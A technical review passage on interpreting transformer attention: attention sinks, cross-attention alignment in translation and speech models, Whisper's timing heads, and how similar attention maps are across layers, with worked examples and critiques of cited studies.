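In a vision model that Fesser and colleagues trained from scratch, gating reduced the number of no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The claim that gating removes attention sinks may therefore hold only for no-op sinks, though these studies don't include the same count for a language model.

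In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) studied whether a decoder's first token can carry information about the prompt. In an unmodified model it can't, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the rest of the prompt. They confirmed that its vector was nearly the same for every input in two vision-language models. They then lifted the mask for the first token in one layer while the model processed the prompt, so that the token could collect information from the image and the question.

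After this change, the first token's vector was enough to identify which of 500 inputs it came from with up to 68% accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. The share of attention it received from later tokens also fell, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 in the text model Llama-3.1-8B. In the vision-language models, average accuracy over four tests was 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with the best alternative, after Zhu and colleagues had chosen the layer separately for each model and test.

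The experiment shows that researchers can make a sink carry information, but it doesn't establish that ordinary first-token sinks do. Unlike the first token, a separator or full stop later in the text can attend to everything before it. Researchers have to measure case by case whether such a sink carries information.

### What a stripe says about a head

When the sink's value vector is close to zero, the stripe in an attention map shows where the head is idle but explains nothing about the text. The head adds very little at a position whose row has 0.93 on the start token, and is almost fully active where that weight is 0.08. Fu and colleagues average the gate over many tokens to estimate how active each head is. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a few heads were consistently active and many were mostly idle. This average doesn't measure a head's effect on the prediction, since later layers may not use what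 an active head adds.

People who plot attention maps sometimes hide the sink's column and rescale the remaining weights to make the other words visible. The rescaled weights no longer show how much the sink gates the head's output. In the example, "cat" would get 0.67 whether the head was active or nearly switched off. A more careful plot would keep the sink's weight, and researchers could use norm-based analysis to check whether the sink contributes little.

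In models with explicit gates, the attention map no longer shows whether a head was active. A row may have a clear peak on "cat" although the gate then multiplies the head's output by 0.07. One therefore has to read the gate values as well, even though maps without stripes look easier to interpret. In the gpt-oss models, the weight missing from each row shows how active the head was. If the weights on actual tokens add up to only 0.07, the head was nearly inactive.

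## What does cross-attention reveal about a translation or a transcript?

Cross-attention assigns weights over the input for each word the decoder produces. In translation and speech recognition, we can compare these weights with a standard outside the model, such as the source word a bilingual reader would match to each translated word, or the moment when the speaker said each transcribed word. Transformer cross-attention often looks wrong by this standard. We can still learn something from some of these apparent errors about how the model made its prediction, though less than some papers have concluded.

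### Word alignment and its error rate

*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) defines word alignment as the task of finding which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. A word can correspond to several others, as German "übermorgen" does to "the day after tomorrow". Before neural networks, translation systems needed alignments to learn how to translate phrases. The program GIZA++ learned these alignments from sentences paired with their translations, without hand-made alignments. Li notes that it remained the best available aligner well into the 2010s, so researchers still compare other methods with it.

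To score a method, annotators first mark the links they are sure of and any others they consider possible. The alignment error rate is then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links the method proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of sure and possible links together. The bars stand for the number of links in a set. Suppose a model translates "Die Katze schläft." as "The cat sleeps." and the four sure links join each English word and the full stop to their German counterparts. If the method links "sleeps" to the German full stop but gets the other three links right, the error rate is 1 − (3 + 3) / (4 + 4), or 25%. The error rate does not penalize a method for leaving out a link that is only possible.

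The usual way to extract an alignment from attention is to average the heads of one layer and link each translated word to the source token with the largest weight. Every translated word then gets exactly one link, even if the annotators gave it several or none.

### Errors that point to the end of the sentence

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) applied this procedure to a German-English Transformer with six layers of four heads each. They trained it on 1.9 million sentence pairs and tested it on 508 hand-aligned pairs. They chose cross-attention partly because pruning experiments had suggested that translation models depend on it more than on self-attention.

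A decoder position takes in one word and predicts the next, so its row of attention weights could be assigned to either word. The table gives the error rate (%) for each choice. GIZA++ has no decoder, so its two figures are the same.

| Method | Link for the predicted word | Link for the word taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Attention weights, with more influence for heads that affect the output more | 47.6 | 27.1 |
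| Attention weights, final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| Both changes | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| Norm-based analysis | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Attention weights align the decoder's input word with the source much better than they align the word it predicts. But the model already has the English input word and only has to find its German counterpart, so this alignment doesn't show what led the model to choose that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore analysed the links for the predicted word, which are clearest in the fifth layer.

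In that layer, 60.6% of the errors were links to the sentence's final punctuation mark or to the end-of-sentence token that follows it. The end-of-sentence token had a value vector close to zero in every head of the model examined in detail. In each of five models trained with different random seeds, one of the two final tokens had a value vector near zero. In one of the five, it was the punctuation mark.

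This fits the no-op account of attention sinks. When the heads are idle, the cross-attention block adds little from the source, so its output depends mostly on the target prefix (the words translated so far), which reaches it through the residual connection.

Large models have the same kind of sink. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a model for about 200 languages, the end-of-sentence token gets about 83% of cross-attention, averaged over four African languages, while words and other content tokens get about 12%. The paper suggests that the token gets so much attention because it appears in every sentence, but the source-language tag also appears in every sentence and gets only about 2%.

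### How a wrong alignment can be informative

One German test sentence contains "liebe kolleginnen und kollegen", which the reference translates as "ladies and gentlemen". An annotator would link "gentlemen" to "kollegen". The model instead put a large weight on the final tokens, which counts as an alignment error. But an English speaker could guess "gentlemen" from "ladies and" without seeing the German, and the model seems to have relied on those words too.

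To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the vectors of all source words and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. They then did the same with the prefix. The prefix strongly influenced the prediction of "gentlemen", and they used gradients to trace much of that influence to "ladies". Similarly, when the model translated the name "Burtone", which it splits into "bur", "t" and "one", it predicted "bur" almost entirely from the source, but its predictions of the later pieces also depended on the earlier ones.

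Comparing attention with human alignments therefore tests whether an attention map is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the model made its prediction. A map could match the annotators' links perfectly and still be misleading if the model predicted "gentlemen" from "ladies" while its attention pointed at "kollegen".

Across the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often a word gave more than half of its attention to the final tokens.

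| Part of speech | Share of words (%) |
|---|---|
| Adpositions, such as "of" and "for" | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 23.8 |
| Adverbs | 17.3 |
| Proper nouns | 16.0 |
| Pronouns | 14.0 |
| Adjectives | 13.1 |
| Verbs | 12.4 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Numerals | 6.8 |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5 |

The adpositions fit the explanation well, because in English the preceding words often determine the preposition, as in "thanking Mr Burtone for". Numerals fit too, since the model can hardly guess a number from the words before it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to attend to the final tokens. The table only partly supports this, because determiners and auxiliaries are also function words but rank near the bottom, and nouns rank above coordinating conjunctions.

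### Do the weights "largely explain" predictions?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2021 paper's title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The weight on the final tokens indicates roughly how much a layer takes from the source, but not which word of the prefix the model used instead. Finding "ladies" required gradients. The attention map alone also doesn't show that the end-of-sentence token has a value near zero.

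The noise measurements comparing source and prefix are also shown for only one sentence. The part-of-speech table covers all 508 pairs, but linking attention to the prefix requires assumptions about which kinds of words are predictable. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test whether removing the source words with the largest weights changed the predictions.

The masking experiment also supports attention less than it first seems to. Setting the weights on the final tokens to zero and using the next-largest weight reduced the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model still attends to relevant source words. But 60.6% of the errors had involved the final tokens, so correcting all of them would have reduced the rate to roughly 19%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because an English word with no German counterpart still gets a link, but the next-largest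 weight must often have been on the wrong word too.

### Following both texts through the network

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method called ALTI+ that measures the contributions of the source and the prefix together. At each attention block, it splits the output vector into one part for each token and one for the residual connection. It then scores each part by how close it comes to the whole output:

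score = max(0, length of the output − distance between the part and the output)

Here, the length of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its components, and the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Dividing each score by the total gives shares that add up to one. In the following invented example, a cross-attention block outputs (4, 2), which has a length of 6.

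| Part | Attention weight | Vector | Distance from the output | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kollegen" | 0.10 | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| End-of-sentence token | 0.90 | (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Residual connection, carrying the prefix | – | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 | 83% |

ALTI+ multiplies these shares through all layers of the encoder and decoder, as attention rollout does with attention weights. This gives a share for every source word and every earlier word of the translation.

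In the fifth layer of a German-English model, the cross-attention shares gave an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for the weights. The end-of-sentence token contributed almost nothing. On 1,000 sentences, Ferrando and colleagues also found that the more weight this token received, the more the residual connection contributed. The correlation was high in almost every layer, which supports the 2021 account with much more than one example. But some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If a token's value is close to zero, giving it more weight must shrink the source's part and so raise the residual's share. The correlation is evidence of what the block does, but it doesn't measure how much the final word choice depended on the prefix.

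In a second test, Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. The source's share dropped sharply in hallucinations. It was also clearly lower when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. They suspect that the model relies too little on the source when the prefix is in a language with little training data, but say this needs more research.

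ALTI+ also found that the word at a given position contributed 41% of the encoder's output there, and slightly over 47% in the multilingual model. A cross-attention weight on "kollegen" therefore applies to a vector that gets more than half of its content from other words.

The method leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the final step that turns the decoder's vector into word probabilities. As a result, it can show that "ladies" contributed to the prediction at a position, but not why the model predicted "gentlemen" rather than another word.

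### Teaching a second model with the maps

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) evaluate attribution methods without human alignments. They compute attribution maps from a trained translation model and insert them into the attention of an untrained one. They consider a map good if it helps the second model translate. With maps from a small model called Marian-MT, attention averaged over all layers and heads was among the three most useful methods, along with Value Zeroing and a gradient method applied to the encoder's last layer. The best maps raised BLEU by 20 to 29 points, depending on the language pair.

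These gains are so large because the maps contain information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps with the finished translation as input and also gave them to the second model during testing. They present this as an idealised setting for comparing methods, but it means a map can help the second model by leaking information about the translation, even if the map doesn't reflect how the first model worked.

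The maps that helped most were also the easiest for another Transformer to reproduce. This may favour attention, since a Transformer produced it. Attention's advantage also depended on the model. With maps from the larger mBART, Value Zeroing was best everywhere, and attention maps made German-English translation worse in three of the four ways of inserting them.

### Cross-attention in speech models

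Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, uses cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken. *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) uses it to decide when a live translation system should output a word. If a new word attends mainly to the latest stretch of audio, the system may need more speech, whereas attention to older audio suggests that it has received enough. To get these weights, the system runs the decoder a second time with the new word as input. The weights therefore belong to the input word, and weights of this kind aligned better in the German-English model.

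In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind such uses. They trained an English speech recogniser with 125 million parameters, six decoder layers and eight heads per layer. They also used two models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, that transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings were speeches from the European Parliament.

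The comparison used saliency maps, which show which parts of the audio influenced each word. The input is a spectrogram, a grid that shows the energy of the sound at each time and frequency. The SPES method divides it into regions, blanks out a random half of them, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. It repeats this 20,000 times and combines the results into a map. Computing the maps took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while transcribing the same recordings and extracting the attention took two and a half minutes.

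Papi and colleagues made a second kind of saliency map by blanking out positions in the encoder's output, which cross-attention uses. The table shows Pearson correlations between attention and both kinds of map for the smallest model.

| Decoder layer | Single heads, with the audio | Average of heads, with the audio | Average of heads, with the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
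| 2 | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.443 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.578 | 0.745 |
| 6 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| Average of all layers | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.577 | 0.752 |

Attention in the first two layers is almost unrelated to the saliency maps. From the fourth layer on, the average of the heads matches them more closely than any single head does. In the larger models, the average over all layers reached 0.62 to 0.63 for English transcription, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for Italian transcription and for translation in both directions.

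Before computing these figures, Papi and colleagues removed the tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text and normalised the attention to reduce the effect of sinks. The correlations would probably have been lower with raw heatmaps.

### Is a correlation of 0.5 half an explanation?

Papi and colleagues conclude from these numbers that cross-attention accounts for 49–63% of the input's relevance and 52–75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, but a correlation coefficient is not a share. Its square is the share of variance that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 35% for a coefficient of 0.588 and 57% for 0.752.

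Even the squared correlation doesn't measure how much of the relevant audio the attention covers. Suppose a recording has eight time frames, and only the first two matter, both equally. If attention is spread evenly over the first four frames, it covers everything that matters, yet the correlation is 0.58. If all the attention is on the first frame, it misses half of what matters, but the correlation is higher, at 0.65.

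The correlation also depends on how the researchers make the saliency maps. Attention has no frequency axis, so they had to reduce the spectrogram's saliency to one number per time step. In development tests, taking the maximum across frequencies gave a correlation of 0.572, and taking the average gave 0.459. For the encoder's output, the correlation was 0.543 when they blanked out 10% of the positions at a time and 0.746 when they blanked out 70%. They sensibly chose the settings that did best in a separate test of the saliency maps, but these choices change the correlation by as much as the 0.03 to 0.18 that they attribute to context mixing. That difference may also come partly from the method, since the two kinds of map blank out different things.

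The separate test, called deletion, blanks out the audio in steps of 5%, starting with the parts that a map ranks highest, and records how quickly the transcript deteriorates. Higher scores are better. Cross-attention scored 41.2, the saliency map reduced to time steps 52.9, and the full saliency map 91.3. Most of the gap between the first and last scores therefore comes from losing the frequencies, which no map over time alone could show. Comparing cross-attention with the reduced saliency map is fairer, but the difference between them is hard to judge without the score of a random ranking, which Papi and colleagues don't report.

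SPES also has an advantage in this test because it finds important regions by blanking them out, which is also how deletion scores them. Papi and colleagues acknowledge that SPES is an attribution method with its own errors and call it a "silver" reference, since no true explanation is available. The results are good evidence that cross-attention in the later layers broadly follows the audio that matters and is less accurate than a much slower method, but they don't establish that cross-attention provides half of an explanation.

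### Finding when a word was spoken

Timing is easier to check because people can mark it in a recording. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) studied the 384 cross-attention heads of the medium-sized Whisper model. They counted a word as correct if its estimated end was within 50 milliseconds of the true one. The table gives F1 scores on TIMIT, a collection of recordings with detailed phonetic transcriptions.

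| Source of the timings | Text given to the decoder as | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head for each recording, chosen with the true timings | word pieces | 76.0 |
| Best single head for each recording, chosen with the true timings | characters | 90.4 |
| Average of all heads in the upper half of the decoder | word pieces | 64.0 |
| Whisper's own fixed selection of heads | word pieces | 41.2 |
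| Ten heads chosen by how concentrated their maps are | characters | 80.7 |
| Gradients with respect to the encoder's output | word pieces | 63.2 |

A few heads follow the speech closely, although Whisper's training did not require them to. When the text was split into characters, 20 of the 384 heads supplied the best attention map for 95% of the recordings, so most heads are of little use for timing. Choosing the wrong heads can be worse than averaging across heads, as Whisper's own selection shows.

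Yeh and colleagues look for good heads without knowing the true timings by treating each row and column of an attention map as a vector and adding up the vectors' lengths. A four-by-four map with all its weight on the diagonal scores 8, one with all its weight in a single column scores 6, and a uniform one scores 4. The score is therefore higher when each token attends to one place and different tokens attend to different places.

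Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over heads and layers could improve timing estimates, because averages match saliency better. The Whisper results suggest otherwise, at least if one can identify the right heads. The first study measures agreement with saliency, while the second measures timing. These can differ because a model may need the audio around a word to recognise it, so a map that marks exactly when the word was spoken can leave out audio that influenced the prediction. This may also be why gradients do worse at timing than the best heads, though Yeh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

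### Heads that attend to the right context without using it

Many current translation systems are large language models without an encoder, in which self-attention replaces cross-attention. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on translations that depend on earlier sentences. The German translation of "it", for instance, depends on the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" refers to. The model is given the correct translation and others that differ in one word, and passes if it assigns the correct one the highest probability.

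Maka and colleagues made one head at a time put 99% of the ambiguous word's attention on a relevant word, such as the noun, and measured the change in accuracy. Testing every head with every word pair would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they computed the gradient of a loss with respect to each attention weight and tested mainly the 3% with the most promising gradients. This saved more than 96% of the computation and let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity.

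Heads that already gave the relevant word a lot of attention often brought no improvement when forced to give it more. Maka and colleagues also tried reducing the attention of two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, one of which attends from a translated pronoun to the same pronoun in the source. Accuracy stayed within the margin of error as they varied the weight from 1% to 99%. If the heads had already been helping as much as they could, lowering the weight should have reduced accuracy. A heatmap of these heads would seem to explain why the model chose the correct pronoun, but the model did about as well with almost none of their attention on the relevant word.

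They suspect that these two heads are dispensable because other heads attend to the same words. Changing several heads at once would test this directly.

Training three other heads, one at a time, to attend more to a relevant word raised accuracy on German pronouns by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points from 83.1%, with little effect on general translation quality. The gradients identified such heads fairly well when averaged over a whole dataset, but were much less reliable for single sentences. The gradient could change sign as the attention weight increased, so extra attention to the same word could help at one weight and hurt at another.

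## How similar are attention maps from one layer to the next?

In most large language models, neighbouring layers have very similar attention maps when researchers average the maps over all heads. Individual heads resemble each other less, and some of the similarity comes from the weight that nearly every layer puts on the first token and on recent tokens.

Similarity between layers is separate from how peaked or striped each map is. For example, two layers with the same diagonal map are as similar as two layers with the same vertical stripe.

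### Ways to compare two layers

The most common measure is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Researchers compute it between each query's attention rows in the two layers, then average over queries and texts.

Researchers also have to decide which heads to compare. They can average all the maps in each layer and compare the averages, or they can compare single heads. To compare single heads, they can pair them by number (head 1 with head 1) or pair each head with the most similar head in the other layer.

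Here is an invented example with three layers of two heads each. The query can attend to two tokens.

| Layer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

| Divergence in bits | Averaged maps | Heads paired by number | Each head with its closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
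| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Layers A and B have the same two heads in a different order, so pairing heads by number makes identical layers look completely different. Layer C has no head like those in layer A, but the two layers have the same averaged map. Averaging can only make layers look more alike, because the divergence between two averages is never larger than the average divergence between heads paired one to one.

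Pairing each head with its closest counterpart has a different weakness, because several heads can share one counterpart. If both heads of a layer D were (1, 0), each would have a perfect match in layer A, so the divergence from D to A would be 0. But the second head of A would have no match in D, so the divergence from A to D would be 0.5.

Other measures use only the tokens with the largest weights. Overlap is the share of one layer's top k tokens that are also among the other layer's top k. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, measure instead how much attention a layer gives to the tokens that an earlier layer ranked highest:

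coverage = weight layer b gives to layer a's top k tokens / weight layer b gives to its own top k tokens

Suppose layer b gives five tokens weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and layer a's top two are the first and third. The layers share one of their top two tokens, so the overlap is 50%. But the coverage is 0.65 / 0.70, or 93%, because layer b gives the third token only slightly less weight than the second.

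### Translation models

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer*, compared every pair of layers in an English-German Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers, each with eight heads. They computed the divergence for each head, apparently pairing heads by number, and averaged the results.

In self-attention, layers 2 to 6 had almost the same attention weights, and only layer 1 differed. Cross-attention varied more, with good similarity only among two or three neighbouring layers. Xiao and colleagues had expected self-attention to be stable because, for example, a subject and its verb belong together at any depth. They suggest that cross-attention varies more because it has to capture the correspondence between two languages.

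But their standard for similarity was loose. To decide which layers could use the same map, they subtracted the divergence from its maximum (0.69 with natural logarithms) and required the result to reach a threshold. Thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 worked best for self-attention, and 0.4 to 0.5 for cross-attention. With a threshold of 0.3, a group of layers could qualify with an average divergence of 0.39, more than half the maximum. Layers 2 to 6 may have been much more similar than this threshold required.

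They wanted to speed up the decoder, so they probably measured the decoder's self-attention. If so, the causal mask accounts for a little of the similarity, since it makes the first row the same in every map.

Pairing heads by number also makes the result harder to interpret. He, Ravula and colleagues point out in *RealFormer* (2020) that head numbers don't correspond between layers of an ordinary Transformer, so pairing by number is no better than pairing at random. If randomly paired heads in layers 2 to 6 had almost the same weights, the heads within each of those layers would also have to be very similar. But researchers have found specialised heads in translation models, so the similarity may have been looser than Xiao and colleagues' description suggests.

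He and colleagues built RealFormer, a model in which heads with the same number correspond across layers. Each head adds the attention scores of the same-numbered head in the previous layer to its own before the softmax. They trained one BERT-base model with this change and one without it, then compared same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers on 8,192 texts. The heads' attention distributions diverged much less in RealFormer, especially in the middle layers. They treat the ordinary model's figures only as a reference, since they expected its pairings to be random.

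### Large language models

In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the layers of LLaMA2-7B, Gemma-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B. They used 100 samples from PIQA, a set of short questions about everyday physical tasks, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| What they compared | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Maps averaged over heads, most pairs of layers | around 0.05 |
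| Heads paired by number, neighbouring layers | around 0.2 |
| Heads paired at random, neighbouring layers | similar to pairing by number |
| Each head with its closest counterpart, neighbouring layers | below 0.1 in most layers |

The comparisons of averaged maps cover both datasets and all pairs of layers, while those of single heads cover only neighbouring layers on GSM8K. This difference doesn't explain why single heads diverged more, because averaged maps from neighbouring layers were even more similar, with divergences below 0.05.

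The order of the results follows largely from the mathematics, so only the sizes of the differences are informative. Averaging the heads can't give a higher divergence than pairing them by number. Choosing the closest head in the next layer also can't give a higher divergence than choosing one at random does on average, and LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B have 32 heads per layer to choose from. The rise from 0.05 with averaging to 0.2 with pairing by number shows that the heads within a layer differ considerably from one another. The fall to below 0.1 with the closest head shows that most heads have a fairly close counterpart in the next layer.

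To judge whether 0.1 is low, we need to know how closely a head matches its best counterpart in an unrelated model. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, using two sizes each of the Transformer language models BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. They ran the models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. For each head, they looked for the most similar head in another layer of the same model or in a layer of a different model.

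Layers of the same model, or of models from the same family, were more similar than layers of unrelated models, so choosing the best of many candidates does not fully explain the close matches. It probably explains some of the similarity, though, because unrelated models also had pairs of heads that behaved alike. Unrelated models looked less similar when Wu and colleagues compared all the heads of a layer as a group.

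In GPT-2, attention maps were very similar across all layers except the bottom ones. Across the six models, neighbouring layers were sometimes more similar than distant ones, but the general similarity within a model often obscured this pattern. In BERT and XLNet, many higher layers had a head very similar to one in the first layer. Pearson correlation and the distance between maps gave mostly the same results as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

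Mu and colleagues also found that the first layer of LLaMA3-8B differed from the rest on both datasets, while the fifth and sixth were always very similar. They conclude that the similarity of two layers is a fixed property of a model and does not depend on the input, but this claim is based on only two sets of English questions.

The maps were more similar on PIQA than on GSM8K, which Mu and colleagues attribute to PIQA being easier. But the GSM8K prompts were also longer, because each included eight worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none. Attention maps can differ on more tokens in a longer text, so length could explain the difference as well as difficulty does.

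### Do similar maps come from similar queries and keys?

Mu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare queries, keys and values between neighbouring layers, and found them less similar than the attention weights. They concluded that layers attend in a similar way but capture different features and perform different roles.

Two layers could compute the same attention scores with query vectors that look unrelated, because training can produce different coordinates in each layer. Low cosine similarity between their queries is therefore weak evidence that the layers attend differently. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0), their dot product is 1. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, both become (0, 1) and their dot product is still 1, but the cosine similarity between the old query and the new one is 0. Value vectors can also look unrelated in layers that compute the same output,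 since the output matrix can undo a rotation.

Comparing the vectors after the output matrix, which are the f(x) of norm-based analysis, would be a better test of whether two layers move the same information, because all layers add those vectors to the same residual connection. Mu and colleagues' conclusion may well be correct, but low cosine similarity between queries, keys and values doesn't establish it.

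### How an attention sink makes layers look alike

Suppose a query gives the first token a weight of 0.9 in two layers. The remaining 0.1 goes to "cat" in one layer and to "sleeps" in the other, so the divergence between the two rows is only 0.1 bit. If we remove the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, "cat" has all the weight in one layer and "sleeps" has all of it in the other, and the divergence rises to one bit, the maximum.

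More generally, if both layers give the sink the same weight s, then

JSD = (1 − s) × JSD of the other weights, rescaled to add up to one

When the sink has the same weight s in both layers, it adds nothing to the divergence, and every other token's contribution is multiplied by 1 − s. If the sink's weight differs between the layers, that difference increases the divergence.

The next table shows what a divergence of 0.05 bit would mean for the other tokens at different sink weights. The values are calculated, not measured.

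| Weight on the sink in both layers | Divergence between the other weights, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the ungated language model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average. A sink of that size would hide only about half of the divergence between layers, and the averaged maps would still be quite similar without it. But in layers where the sink receives 90% or more of the attention, a divergence of 0.05 is weak evidence that the layers distribute the rest of their attention similarly.

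Sinks can distort comparisons of single heads more, because many heads have stronger sinks than the average. Two heads that each give the first token a weight of 0.8 and agree on nothing else have a divergence of 0.2 bit, which falls to 0.1 bit at a weight of 0.9. When Mu and colleagues paired each head with its closest counterpart, they may have partly matched heads by how much attention they give the first token instead of by which words they attend to. Their comparison apparently included the first token, so it can't separate the two possibilities.

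Sinks would also explain why attention maps in some layers differ from the rest. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that sinks in language models often appear in the middle layers, whereas the first two layers spread attention more evenly and the last focuses on nearby tokens. This fits the unusual maps in the first layer of LLaMA3-8B and the bottom layers of GPT-2.

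Shin, Oh and Oh (2025), in *OrthoRank*, observe that attention maps differ little between layers once the attention sink has appeared, at layer 4 in Llama-2-13B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. They mention this in passing to explain why they studied the tokens' vectors instead, and they give no similarity score.

The similarity may last because the first token's vector, taken after normalisation, hardly changed from layer to layer once the sink had appeared. In Mistral-7B, its cosine similarity between any two later layers was close to 1. In Llama-2-13B, it was close to 1 within groups of layers and nearly 0.8 between groups. The vector of an ordinary token, at position 50, changed gradually, so it was similar in neighbouring layers but quite different in distant ones.

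If attention follows the same pattern, the similarity caused by the sink should persist between distant layers, while similarity in attention to other tokens should fade. This is not certain, because each layer has its own query and key matrices. Researchers could test it by removing the first token's weight from every row, rescaling the rest and recomputing the divergence between layers at different distances.

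### Do layers agree on the most important tokens?

Developers of sparse attention, which computes attention over only some of the tokens to save time, have measured top-token agreement directly. If two layers attend mostly to the same tokens, the model may need to search for those tokens only once. Deshmukh and colleagues studied this agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied it in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 69-billion-parameter model, and *Prism Attention* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied it mainly in Qwen3-4B.

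| Study | Text length in tokens | How they chose the top tokens | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 2,300 on average | 256, from maps averaged over heads | Coverage above 98% for most nearby layers |
| Zan and colleagues | 8,192 | One set per layer | Overlap 57.4% and coverage 93.2% for neighbouring layers |
| Tian and colleagues | about 1,000 and 8,000 | 128 for each head | Overlap falls with distance between layers, faster in longer texts |

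The two coverage figures are not directly comparable. Deshmukh and colleagues divide by the weight of the layer's own top tokens, so a perfect choice would score 100%. Zan and colleagues appear to report the share of all attention. The first study also selected about 11% of the tokens in a typical text. In almost all layers and heads, the top 256 tokens held about 95% of the weight, but attention in the first layer was again much flatter.

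In LongCat-Flash-Lite, more than 40% of the top tokens differ between neighbouring layers, yet one layer's selection covers 93% of the next layer's attention. Overlap counts every selected token equally, while coverage weights each by its attention. Tokens near the bottom of the selection receive little attention, so replacing many of them barely changes the coverage. Kendall's τ has a similar problem when unimportant words dominate the comparison.

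Some overlap would also occur by chance. Zan and colleagues used the last 2,048 queries of each text, which could attend to about 7,200 tokens on average. If they selected 2,048 tokens, the number their method uses elsewhere, two random selections would overlap by about 29%, roughly half the measured 57.4%. Their paper describes the selection inconsistently, in one place as the tokens with the largest attention weights and in another as tokens chosen by a small separate scoring network.

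### Agreement between distant layers

Attention maps become less similar as layers get further apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top tokens of layer 16 covered 99% of the attention that the next two layers gave to their own top tokens, but coverage generally declined over longer distances. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the lowest coverage for any pair of layers began to drop noticeably when the layers were more than four apart.

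Tian and colleagues compared layers up to seven apart while Qwen3-4B worked on mathematics and science problems. Overlap fell sharply as the layers got further apart, and it fell faster at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000. Chance may explain some of this difference, because the overlap expected by chance is higher in the shorter text, where 128 tokens are about 13% of the total, than in the longer one, where they are less than 2%.

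Tian and colleagues also appear to have compared heads with the same number in different layers. Since head numbers don't correspond between layers, their overlap figures probably underestimate how well each head agrees with its closest counterpart. Deshmukh and colleagues avoided this problem by mapping each head to the most similar head in the earlier layer.

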